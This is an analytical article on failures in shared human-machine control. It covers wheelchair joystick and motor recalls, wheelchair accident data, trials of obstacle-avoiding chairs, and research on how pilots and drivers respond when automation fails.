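Electric wheelchairs have no flight recorders. When a rider is hurt, the hospital records the injury, but usually nobody examines the chair. Most of the detailed evidence about control failures therefore comes from recalls, in which the manufacturer has to describe the fault. Two recent recalls involved controls that could move a chair without a command, and the FDA placed both in its most serious class.

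### A joystick that could skip its safety check

The Belgian company mo-Vis makes alternatives to the standard wheelchair joystick, including small ones for people who can move little more than a finger or their chin. On 10 July 2025 it told customers about a fault in the built-in software of its joysticks for R-net, a common wheelchair control system.

When a user switches on an electric wheelchair, the software should first check that the stick is in neutral. If a sleeve or lap tray is pressing the stick forwards, the chair should stay still until the stick returns to the centre. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Micro Joystick Rnet* (2025), slight variations in task timing could make the mo-Vis software skip this check. The chair would then respond to the pressure on the stick and drive off at power-up.

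A joystick with this fault could start normally hundreds of times before the timing went wrong, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. Formal methods, which check every possible order of events mathematically, might catch it. The FDA gives the cause as device design, so the joystick could fail without any part wearing out or breaking.

The public notice, the FDA's *Electrical Wheelchair Component Correction*, describes the problem more loosely, as the chair ignoring the neutral setting, which could suggest that it keeps moving after the user centres the stick. The technical entry mentions only movement at power-up with the stick off-centre, so centring it would presumably stop the chair. But a person who steers with the chin may need several seconds to find a stick that has swung out of place.

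The FDA knew of one injury and no deaths. Its entry for one of the affected models lists three units on the US market, all in Texas. With so few joysticks in use, one injury is very weak evidence of how often the fault occurs.

Despite the recall's class, mo-Vis told customers to install the corrected software, version 2.6, at the joystick's next annual maintenance. A chair serviced the week before the letter arrived could therefore keep the fault for almost a year. Until then, users could check that nothing was leaning on the joystick before switching on, but only if they were able to see it and remove any object.

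### A motor that could ignore the stop command

The SmartDrive MX2+ is a motorised wheel that attaches to a manual wheelchair. Its SpeedControl Dial, mounted on the frame, lets the user start the motor, adjust its speed and stop it by pressing the dial inward. Max Mobility, part of the wheelchair maker Permobil, recalled the dial in three steps.

| Date | Dials covered | Fault | Complaints | Serious injuries |
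|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Made from August 2023 to November 2024 | Circuit board | 646 by 12 December | 3 |
| 28 March 2025 | Made from August 2023 to March 2025 | Circuit board | 781 in total | 5 in total |
| 12 August 2025 | All, made since April 2022 | Intermittent cable connection | 54, possibly related | 2 |

The totals for the circuit board and the cable connection come from Max Mobility/Permobil's *Max Mobility / Permobil Announces Worldwide Expanded Recall and Removal*. The 781 complaints presumably include the earlier 646, and the five serious injuries presumably include the earlier three. The company did not say whether any of the 54 complaints about the connection are also among the 781, so adding the two figures could count some people twice. The FDA's *Power Assist Device Recall* reports 13 injuries of unstated severity from the circuit-board fault, which probably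 overlap with the five serious ones.

The circuit-board fault could make the motor keep running or start by itself, but it could also make the motor lose power or fail to start. Not every complaint describes unwanted movement, and the company has not published how many involved each problem. The serious injuries were broken bones and a concussion, and nobody died.

While users waited for a corrected dial, the FDA advised them to press the face of their current dial if the motor kept running. But according to the FDA's *Recall Alert*, an intermittent connection could prevent the motor from stopping fully when the user pressed the dial, or start it while the dial was at zero. Every dial had this weakness, including the replacements the company had sent out to fix the circuit board.

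Some owners had bought the dial because of an earlier recall. In May 2023, Permobil recalled the wristbands and Android software that controlled the motor by Bluetooth and offered the dial as one of three wired alternatives, according to New Mobility's *Permobil Pulls SmartDrive SpeedControl Dial Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Permobil points out that none of the recalls concerned the motor unit itself, but that distinction is of little help to a user whose motor will not stop, because the control and the motor work as one machine.

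### Hands against the motor

The SmartDrive is a better example of shared control than the mo-Vis joystick. On a joystick chair, the motors supply all the power and the user only uses the stick to control them. With the SmartDrive, the motor helps push the chair while the user pushes, steers and brakes with both hands on the handrims.

The dial is arguably only a throttle. The motor has no destination and doesn't judge where the chair should go, so the dial would fail Abbink and colleagues' strict definition of shared control. It meets the looser definition because the person and the motor act together, but no software decides how much weight to give each. The dial's faults are evidence about what happens when a person and a motor move a chair together, but not about software that misjudges its user's intentions.

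SmartDrive users have both hands on the wheels, so they can resist the motor. If a chair and rider weighing 100 kg are travelling at 6 km/h, stopping within a metre with the motor off takes a combined force of about 139 newtons from the hands, ignoring friction. If the motor keeps pushing with 60 newtons, the hands have to supply 199, or about 100 each. A strong user may manage that, but it may be too much for someone with a weak grip, and the chair turns if one hand grips harder than the other. Joystick chairs generally have no handrims, so their riders depend on the off switch when the controls fail.

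### How wheelchair users get hurt

Recalls describe faults in detail but cover few of the accidents. Swedish hospitals and police recorded 743 accidents with electric wheelchairs and mobility scooters on roads and paths between 2001 and May 2017. In 427 of them, the driver did not collide with another road user. Of these, 71% ended with the device tipping over and 16% with the driver falling out of it. A change in ground level, typically a kerb, caused 34%.

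These falls were at least as dangerous as collisions with traffic. Thirteen per cent of the falls caused severe injuries, compared with 4% of the 316 collisions. Ten people died in falls and 12 in collisions. Of the most serious injuries in the falls, 40% were to the hip and 29% to the head, and both kinds often leave lasting disability. Two-thirds of the collisions involved cars, trucks or buses, and about half of those happened on zebra crossings.

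Accidents involving electric wheelchairs and scooters tripled between 2007 and 2016 in the ten Swedish hospital regions with complete records. The number of these vehicles was probably growing too, so the risk to each user may have risen much less. The records don't separate the two kinds of vehicle, so they don't show a rate for electric wheelchairs alone.

SCIRE Project's *Falls, Accidents, Repair and Maintenance Issues With Adverse Effects* also summarises several surveys that found many falls among people with spinal cord injury. In one, almost 20% of 759 people remembered falling in the previous year, and 10.4% had been injured. In another, researchers checked on participants every month for a year, during which 31% fell and 14% were injured. Monthly checks may catch falls that people would forget over a year, though the two groups may also have differed.

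Many of the people in such surveys use manual chairs. In *Perspectives of wheelchair users with spinal cord injury on fall circumstances*, a study of 32 people, 13 of the 23 manual-chair users and 4 of the 9 powered-chair users fell. The groups are too small to show which type of chair is safer.

### Device, driver or surroundings

The Swedish analysis had no category for a failed motor or controller. It sorted accidents without another road user into kerbs, rough terrain, fixed objects, poor surfaces, excessive speed, evasive action and a miscellaneous group. The first four categories account for 64% of these accidents. Device failures could be among the other 36%, but they could also be among the kerb accidents, since a chair that surged off a pavement by itself would probably count as a kerb accident.

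In about 68 accidents, people fell out of the device, typically when it stopped suddenly or moved unexpectedly. A faulty controller could explain these falls, but so could a pothole or a slip of the hand on the joystick. Only an inspection of the chair could tell these causes apart.

Wheelchair breakdowns are common. *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* cites earlier research in which 45–63% of wheelchairs needed a repair or failed within six months, with a third of the failures harming or inconveniencing the user. Front casters, the small swivelling wheels, account for 27% of failures. A broken caster can tip the rider out, but it is not a failure of shared control. In powered chairs, the electronics and power systems need repair most often, according to the SCIRE Project. Breakdowns can injure users, leave them stranded or make them miss work.

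A single accident can also have several causes. Elizabeth Peterson, an occupational therapist who studied full-time wheelchair and scooter users, told Medical Xpress (2024) that falls typically result from interacting physical, behavioural, environmental or psychological risk factors. For example, a rider may cross rough ground too fast on a caster that needed replacing months ago. Recording that fall as user error alone or device failure alone would be misleading.

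Newer reports to the FDA show that the numbers depend heavily on who files them. beudamed's *Post-Market Surveillance*, an outside tally of FDA data, lists 1,146 reports on powered wheelchairs from July 2024 to June 2026, up from 355 in the previous two years. Reported malfunctions rose from 116 to 875, while injuries rose only from 230 to 261 and deaths fell from nine to eight. The code "Failure to Shut Off" appears 854 times, and two related codes appear almost exactly as often, so the same reports probably carry all three.

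Such a uniform surge suggests that one manufacturer reported the same problem many times. The SmartDrive dial is a plausible source because its recalls fall in the same period and drew a similar number of complaints, but the tally does not include device names. Whatever the source, the surge does not show that electric wheelchairs in general became three times as dangerous.

Hospital records probably understate device failures because doctors treat the patient and don't examine the chair. FDA reports have the opposite bias because people tend to contact a manufacturer when they suspect its product. Neither source can be used to determine the share of wheelchair injuries caused by control failures. The Rehabilitation Engineering Design Laboratory at Ohio State University is now analysing FDA reports to identify common contributing factors, which may narrow the range of estimates.

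### Trials of chairs that avoid obstacles

The accident record covers almost no chairs that steer around obstacles, so the evidence on them comes from small trials. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one in a narrow corridor of a University of Michigan building. They set up eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures along a zigzag course of about 25 metres. The 21 participants were aged 18 to 45 and had no impairment, and 95% had never used a wheelchair. Each went through the course twice by joystick, twice with the chair driving itself, and twice with control shared between them and the chair.

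| Mode | Total collisions | Collisions per run | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 27 | 0.6 | 92 s |
| Fully autonomous | 158 | 3.8 | 73 s |
| Shared control | 18 | 0.4 | 73 s |

Shared control performed clearly better than full autonomy, but its difference from manual driving could easily be due to chance (p = 0.126). Everyone used the joystick first and shared control last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Five shared-control runs ended early because of a collision, compared with two in each of the other modes.

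The autonomous chair hit something almost four times in 25 metres, so the low count under shared control is probably due more to people correcting the chair than to the chair's own obstacle avoidance. Someone who relied on the chair because they could not steer well might not manage those corrections.

The arbitration rule could also work against such a person. The chair combines the path indicated by the user's joystick movements with one from its own planner, and it gives the user more weight the more often they move the stick. The published formula for that weight is 1 − e^k, where k is the number of recent inputs. This gives negative weights, so the exponent is probably missing a minus sign. With 1 − e^(−k), the user's weight is 0 for no input, 0.63 for one input and 0.86 for two. A user whose weak hand manages only one slow movement would have less authority than someone who taps the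 stick repeatedly, and the chair could treat an involuntary spasm as strong intent.

In *SWADAPT1*, the French researchers Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler system. They asked 23 experienced wheelchair users with neurological conditions to drive three circuits with the assistance on and off, without telling them when it was on. On the hardest circuit, 61% had collisions without it and 39% with it. With assistance, total collisions fell from 46 to 15, and the drivers took about five seconds longer on a three-minute course.

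Some drivers did worse with assistance, despite the better average. In the published results for that circuit, 11 people had fewer collisions with assistance, seven had the same number and five had more. Four of those five had hit nothing without it. This may be chance, or the assistance may interfere with some people who already drive well.

Leblong and colleagues excluded people who had difficulty driving, so that every participant could keep control if the assistance failed. That was a sensible precaution for a prototype, but it left out the people most likely to need the system, and recruiting them safely remains hard. No technical failure occurred during the trial, so it offers no evidence about how even skilled drivers would have coped with one.

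### Disabled drivers with a commercial add-on

LUCI is a commercial kit that adds radar, ultrasonic sensors and depth cameras to an electric wheelchair. It divides the surroundings into eight zones and, ten times a second, calculates how fast the chair may move in each. If the user's command exceeds the limit, LUCI reduces the speed.

In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues combined LUCI with REACT, software that can also change the chair's direction. When LUCI would slow the chair sharply, REACT compares 21 directions within a 120-degree cone around the user's chosen direction and picks the one that best combines safety with closeness to that choice. Safe commands pass through unchanged.

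Four disabled drivers tried the system in a busy hospital. Three completed enough sessions for a comparison of safety incidents, which included collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by staff.

| Driver | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65-year-old with ALS, a disease that destroys motor nerves; joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 64-year-old paralysed from the neck down; breath-operated control | 16 | 9 | 3 |
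| 29-year-old with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing; joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The least skilled driver gained most, which supports building these systems for people who struggle to steer. But he did better with LUCI alone than with LUCI and REACT together. Loke and colleagues suggest that the changes of direction disoriented him because he could not see well enough to tell why the chair had turned. He later preferred a setting that redirected it less. Software can therefore disorient its user even when it avoids an obstacle correctly.

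One of the researchers works for LUCI's maker, and three drivers are too few to support a general rate. The trial is still more informative than a corridor test with first-time users, because its participants were the kind of people who would use the product.

LUCI (2021) reports that its drop-off protection was more than 99% effective in its own kerb tests. The company also reports that its collision avoidance always slowed the chair before a detected stationary object and stopped it before contact about 95% of the time. The slowing result excludes objects that the sensors missed. No independent group appears to have published accident rates for LUCI chairs in daily use.

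How much protection a system that works 99% of the time offers depends on how much the driver relies on it. If a careful driver makes one mistake a month that would take the chair off a kerb, a system that misses one in 100 would let the chair fall about once in eight years. If the driver comes to rely on the system to stop the chair at two kerbs a day, the same miss rate would mean about seven falls a year.

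Engineers at Northwestern University planned to offer REACT to all LUCI users as an option by the end of 2025, according to the university's *Accelerating the Accessibility and Safety of Power Wheelchairs* (2023). In the hospital trial, the software still ran on a separate laptop connected by Wi-Fi. If that connection dropped in daily use, the chair would need to fall back on LUCI's speed limits without a jolt.

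### What the sensors miss

Drop-offs are harder to detect than walls because the danger is a missing surface. The French system did not try to detect them and stopped only for obstacles that stick up from the ground. LUCI's sensors are designed to detect drop-offs, but its maker warns that sudden changes in light can interfere with them and that they may register mud, snow or water as firm ground. At high speed, the chair may also go over an edge that the system has detected, because LUCI avoids emergency braking, which could tip the chair or throw the rider out.

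A wheelchair that relies on lasers or cameras to detect obstacles may plan a path straight into a clean glass door, because light passes through it. Ultrasound bounces off glass, but if it hits at an angle, the echo may miss the sensor. Neither the Michigan nor the French trial reported a test with glass.

The people in the Michigan corridor were inflatable and stood still, but real pedestrians step out from doorways. LUCI states that its system may not detect fast-moving objects in time. It may also miss anything thinner than about three centimetres, such as a cable. The system is designed to ignore obstacles above the chair's base to let users park under tables, so it does not protect them from a table edge at chest height. Raising the seat also lifts a front sensor, so the system then detects fewer low objects such as speed bumps.

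False alarms also carry a risk. From its own road and home tests, LUCI reported a figure of about 4% for cases in which an experienced user would have had to override the system when there was no real obstacle. The company does not say exactly what the 4% is a share of. If it means one manoeuvre in 25, a person who makes 50 a day would press the override about twice a day. That could become a habit, and the user might then override the system when the obstacle is real.

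If sensor data go missing or become corrupt, LUCI stops the chair and alerts the user with a light and a sound. If this happens on a zebra crossing, the user has to notice the alert, understand it and reach the override before the traffic moves.

### The driver is also the person at risk

A wheelchair user is usually driving alone and is the person most likely to be hurt when shared control fails. Bystanders are also at risk, and made up 7.6% of the people affected in one older set of wheelchair accidents. In surgery, a robot failure endangers the patient rather than the surgeon. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, but they have a colleague and years of training for emergencies.

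The disability that makes someone need an electric wheelchair often also stops them from protecting themselves in a fall. Someone with paralysed arms cannot put out a hand, and someone who cannot stand cannot step off a chair that is rolling towards a road. Some users leave the seat belt off so they can get clear of a tipping chair, according to LUCI, but a sudden stop can then throw them out. Users with reduced sensation may also find it harder to notice an injury, and Laura Rice, who worked with Peterson on the study of falls, told Medical Xpress that even a small cut can become a bigger problem for them.

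Emergency controls are usually designed for people who can use a hand. Most joystick chairs stop when the driver lets go of the stick, which is a simple and effective safeguard. People who drive by sipping and puffing on a tube often use latch control, in which one breath starts the chair and it keeps moving until another stops it. If the tube slips from the mouth at 3 km/h and the user needs four seconds to recover it, the chair travels more than three metres. The driver in the hospital trial who used such a tube already had trouble with its position and with blocked filters.

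Designers can put the stop control where each user can reach it. Loke and colleagues let participants connect the override to switches placed to suit them. A separate switch operated with the head or elbow would also help when the main control fails, provided it stops the motors without going through the faulty part.

Taking away a faulty chair can also harm its user. When Permobil withdrew the SmartDrive dial, users could still control the motor with a different switch or a watch, or push the chair by hand if they were strong enough. But someone who can move only a finger may lose all independent movement without a joystick. About 40% of wheelchair repairs for US veterans took more than a month, according to a Veterans Health Administration report cited in *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality*, and one caster repair took 210 days. People without a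 working chair may have to stay in bed, which puts them at risk of pressure sores and keeps them from getting to work.

This may explain why mo-Vis left its joysticks in use until their annual maintenance, despite a fault that the FDA believed could cause death. Withdrawing the joysticks at once could have been worse for some users. Sending a technician to each user within a few weeks would have reduced the time they were at risk without taking away anyone's chair.

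## What people do in the first seconds after a failure

A user whose wheelchair surges towards a kerb has seconds to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out. Each step can go wrong in its own way, and people often confuse the names for these problems.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The person checks a reliable machine too rarely | A surgeon stops measuring bone cuts because they have always matched the screen |
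| Loss of situation awareness | The person no longer knows what is happening or what will happen next | A pilot does not realise that the aircraft is slowing down |
| Mode error | The person's action would suit a different setting of the machine | A wheelchair user has switched off obstacle avoidance, forgets this, and drives at a doorpost expecting the chair to steer around it |
| Automation surprise | The machine does something the person did not expect and cannot at once explain | A wheelchair turns away from the table its user wants to park under |
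| Startle | A sudden, intense event causes a reflex and a burst of stress | A loud alarm makes a pilot flinch |
| Loss of skill | The person knows what to do but has become worse at doing it by hand | A surgeon who nearly always uses a robot is slow to finish an operation without it |

Complacency does not always make a pilot lose track of what the aircraft is doing, and a faulty instrument can cause even an attentive pilot to lose track. In a mode error, a person takes an unsuitable action. An automation surprise often follows a moment later, when the machine does not respond as the person expected.

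### Noticing the failure

People monitor a machine less carefully when its reliability rarely changes. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several simplified cockpit tasks at once while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout missed far more failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. People were good at noticing failures when they had only the gauges to watch. Complacency therefore seems to result partly from how people divide limited attention, and warning someone who is already busy to pay more attention may not help much.

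A failure that causes no noise or jolt is especially easy to miss. In a driving simulator, de Winter and Stanton found that people using automation responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often failed to react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. Similarly, when a bone map shifts during surgery, nothing looks or sounds different until the saw cuts in the wrong place.

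Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where someone follows the machine's wrong directions. Complacency can explain an error of omission, but a person can make an error of commission while watching the machine closely. The Australian surgeon avoided an error of commission by measuring a bone cut that the robot had wrongly confirmed.

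Even someone who notices a failure at once may not know enough about the situation to take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having people choose routes for a car journey with one of five levels of help from an expert system, from no help to leaving the whole decision to the system. When the system failed and everyone had to choose alone, people who had left the decision to the system took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as those who had worked without help, but understood less of what those facts meant.

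Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively making decisions to passively following them. The experiment is good evidence that supervising a task prepares people poorly for doing it. It is weaker evidence about physical control, because choosing a route is a slow mental task, while a wheelchair user near a kerb has to move a hand.

### Surprise and startle

Startle and surprise disrupt a pilot's response differently, though pilots often use the words interchangeably. The startle reflex typically begins within a tenth of a second of a sudden stimulus. It includes blinking, raising the shoulders, bending the elbows and closing the fingers (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). If the threat continues, the heart beats faster and stress can interfere with thinking.

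Surprise occurs when an event does not fit the person's picture of the situation. In *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) proposed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. Under this model, a surprised pilot has to replace the mistaken picture before choosing a suitable action, and stress makes that harder. According to Inside Science, lightning during a storm can startle even a pilot who expected it, while an autopilot that suddenly switches off can both startle and surprise the pilot.

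In shared control, a startle reflex could act as a command. If an alarm makes a wheelchair user's arm bend and fingers close, the joystick may move with them. A pilot supervising an autopilot is less exposed to this because their hands are usually off the controls when they flinch.

Automation surprises are common in airliners and usually harmless. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) cites a survey of 200 airline pilots, who reported an average of about three a year each. Of the 180 cases recorded, 90% did not put the aircraft in an undesired state. Only 1%, or about two cases, led to damage, which is too few to establish how often these surprises become dangerous. Pilots discovered 89% of the cases on their own, but often only after the flight had been affected.

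Training can make pilots look better prepared for surprises than they are. In 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that airline pilots practise regularly: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it did in training, but when it came unexpectedly they took longer to respond and followed the procedures less accurately.

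*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* points out that surprise, startle or both could explain these results. To isolate surprise, Landman, Groen and colleagues put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017). The pilots averaged about 7,000 flight hours and had just practised recovering from stalls.

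In one run, the researchers told the pilots to expect a stall when they passed a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed they had moved on to an experiment about disorientation. As the stall began, a researcher asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale displayed beside the throttle, which took their eyes off the instruments. Half the pilots flew the surprise run first.

| Result | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
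|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

Pushing the nose down comes first because a stalled wing must meet the air at a smaller angle before it can work properly again. Pilots failed the criterion even if they pushed the nose down while strongly correcting a roll, for example. The fall from 16 pilots to six therefore does not mean that the other 14 pulled up like the co-pilot of Air France 447.

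Some of the two-second delay must also have come from looking away, so surprise alone accounts for only part of it. But a real failure can also happen while a pilot is looking at something else. In the earlier example from 1,000 feet, where the crew has 6.9 seconds to save a descending aircraft, a 2.1-second delay would use up almost a third of that time.

Surprise made the experienced pilots slower and less orderly, but all 20 recovered safely. None of them met more of the criteria when surprised than when not surprised. Landman and colleagues caution that the practice session was too short to make everyone proficient, and thorough training might make pilots more resistant to surprise.

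In a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a moving simulator, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a cargo shift that pitched the nose up. As they flew, they listened to a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower responses meant that flying and coping with the event left less attention to spare.

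Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a response about 0.05 seconds slower, so maximum startle would add about 0.2 seconds compared with none. Surprise had no clear effect after adjusting for startle and scenario. The engine failure slowed responses by a further 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, so having to control an aircraft with one working engine affected response time more than how startled the pilot felt.

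These findings do not necessarily contradict the stall experiment. Landman and colleagues measured whether pilots did the right things in the right order, while Chen and colleagues measured how quickly pilots could sort numbers at the same time. A pilot may have enough attention left to sort numbers and still misunderstand the problem. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the newer scenarios may have been too easy for pilots to explain.

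Experience may help pilots keep working without making them feel less startled. In the 2026 experiment, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less. But when Chen combined data on 89 airline pilots from four other studies, flight hours had no significant effect on how much startle, surprise, stress or mental effort they reported. Pilots who were generally more anxious reported more stress.

### Choosing a response and carrying it out

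A person under stress may choose an explanation quickly and then defend it. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* describes how a pilot's attention can narrow to evidence that might confirm a wrong explanation. Vlaskamp (2026) writes that stress and surprise can together cause "cognitive lockup". The co-pilot of Air France 447, who kept pulling back on the stick through most of the fall, fits this description, though nobody can know what he was thinking.

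In shared control, the person also has to decide whether to push against the machine or switch it off. People naturally push back, which often works against a small error. But when software keeps repeating its command, as on the 737 MAX, they may keep pushing back until it is too late for switching it off to help.

Cars provide the most data on how long all these steps take together. Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 experiments published by 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation. Many of those drivers had a warning telling them to take over. The wheelchair user approaching a kerb at 3 km/h had only about one second, so even a good warning would come too late unless the user was already watching for trouble.

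After choosing the right response, the person still needs the skill to carry it out. Many pilots and researchers believe that automation erodes this skill, but most of the evidence is correlational. In a 2016 simulator study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, so the study cannot show that lack of practice caused the difference. Pilots with weak manual skills may also have had too little practice to develop them in the first place, rather than having lost them.

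Different skills also fade at different rates. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator in 2014 and found that their control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments had lasted fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In an older laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and on target, then stopped for one or two years. They were worse when they returned but recovered within about 15 minutes. A short refresher course could therefore help, but someone who has to take over mid-task doesn't have 15 minutes to practice.

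A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland provides some of the strongest evidence of skill loss in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from before and after clinics introduced software that points out possible growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The software does not steer the colonoscope, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Still, the drop appeared within months, among experienced doctors who had continued to do some colonoscopies without AI.

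A wheelchair user with a disease such as ALS may gradually lose the ability to steer while the assistance compensates, so nobody notices until the assistance fails. Practice cannot restore that ability, and the user would need a different way to stop the chair.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Automation that does more of a task should help more when it works and leave people less prepared when it fails. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this idea by combining 18 experiments. Their analysis treated a task as having four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which increases when a machine does more of a stage or takes on later ones.

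Researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result for each experiment. This would be +1 if every increase in automation improved the result and −1 if every increase worsened it. The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance by hand after it failed. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

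The harm seemed most likely when a system chose the action rather than only analysing information. By that reasoning, a wheelchair that only warns about a doorpost would leave its user better prepared for a failure than one that decides how to steer around it. But the wheelchair that only warns would prevent fewer collisions if its user could not steer well enough to respond.

Only nine of the 18 experiments reported how well people performed by hand after the automation failed completely. In five of those, including the experiment by Endsley and Kiris (−0.84), more automation went with worse performance. Two found no relationship, and two found better performance with more automation.

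Most of the participants were also not professionals doing complex real work. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Professionals may keep track of a plant in ways that volunteers in a short experiment do not, for example by talking to colleagues and drawing on years of experience with similar equipment.

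In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment could not settle the question. They objected to its choice of automation, its lack of a measure of routine performance and its method of assessing situation awareness. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect. But Onnasch and her colleagues have conceded that their own analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

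The trade-off is therefore well supported for simple tasks and complete breakdowns, but unproven for experts in complex work. Johnson (2025) presents it as clear, which overstates this evidence. Applying it to surgeons or airline pilots is a reasonable precaution, but removing some automation will certainly lose some of its everyday benefit and may not make them better at handling its failures.

### When assistance disappears under the hands

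Most of this research concerns people who supervise a machine or take its advice. In shared control, the person is already steering when a failure occurs, which ought to help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found some support for this in a simulated control task. People performed better in normal operation when a computer carried out the actions, but they recovered from failures less well than when they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

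However, being active does not guarantee that a person is ready to act alone. In 2015, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter had 32 people drive in a simulator with different kinds of force on the steering wheel. Some systems continuously guided the driver towards the centre of the lane, while others pushed only when the car was more than half a metre from the centre. Towards the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

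Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre while it worked, but the drivers steered worse for a short time after it stopped. This didn't happen with the systems that stepped in only beyond the half-metre limit, because the drivers had been doing nearly all the steering themselves and had little to readjust to.

This favours assistance that acts only near a limit, such as a virtual boundary or envelope protection. However, the person may not notice that this assistance has failed until they reach the limit, whereas they feel the loss of continuous guidance much sooner, often while there is still room to recover. A designer could combine the advantages by adding a separate signal that the near-limit assistance is still working.

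People also adapt to assistance while it is working, and many designs do not account for this. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that helps people steer a robot arm, for example to pick up a bite of food. People reached their goals faster and with less joystick movement than with an older method that waits to help until it can predict the user's goal with confidence. However, the system assumes that users do not change their goals or actions in response to the help.

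That assumption simplifies the calculation but would be a poor basis for predicting what happens after a failure. A user who has learned that small movements are enough will probably make a small movement when the help stops. The arm then does too little, and the user has to work out why before trying again.

The wheelchair trials in Michigan, France and the hospital measured how people drove with or without help from the start. The assistance was meant to work throughout, so the trials don't show how people would respond to losing it halfway through a doorway.

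In robotic surgery, teams practise emergency undocking. But a team in an announced drill already knows that an emergency is coming, what kind it is and what to do. Casner's pilots also did well under those conditions. The drill measures how quickly people carry out a response, but not how long they would take to notice the problem and agree to undock the robot.

### What training and design can improve

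Unpredictable practice has some of the most encouraging experimental support. In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and practised one kind at a time. The other ten faced the same kinds in a mixed order, with changing conditions and less information beforehand.

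All 20 then flew a surprise test in which one engine lost power and the rudder became weak. Nine of the ten who had practised with unpredictable failures landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had known what to expect. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The unpredictable group had taken longer to identify some of the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the training by those sessions might have chosen the less effective method.

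However, the unpredictable group did not do significantly better when the airspeed display gave a false reading, a problem that neither group had practised. This suggests that the training taught pilots to recognise and apply certain principles in new circumstances, rather than making them better at handling surprises in general. The tests took place immediately after practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

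Letting pilots experience how a failure develops has had more mixed results. Landman (2023) describes an experiment in which one group of pilots brought a simulated aircraft into a stall themselves, while another started from a paused situation and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They were also slightly better at recognising the signs of a stall, though this difference could be due to chance.

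Airlines also teach short routines for the first moments after a shock. Flight Safety Foundation describes one in which pilots set the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, analyse the problem and then decide. The first three actions steady the aircraft before the pilots try to work out what happened. Vlaskamp reports that major airlines have recently introduced techniques for managing startle and surprise. Pilots' opinions can show whether they are willing to use these techniques, but finding out whether the techniques work requires performance tests.

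A routine of this kind needs a condition that stays safe long enough for the person to think. Level flight with moderate power usually gives a pilot that time, but a surgeon whose robot fails while it is holding a bleeding artery has no equally general first step.

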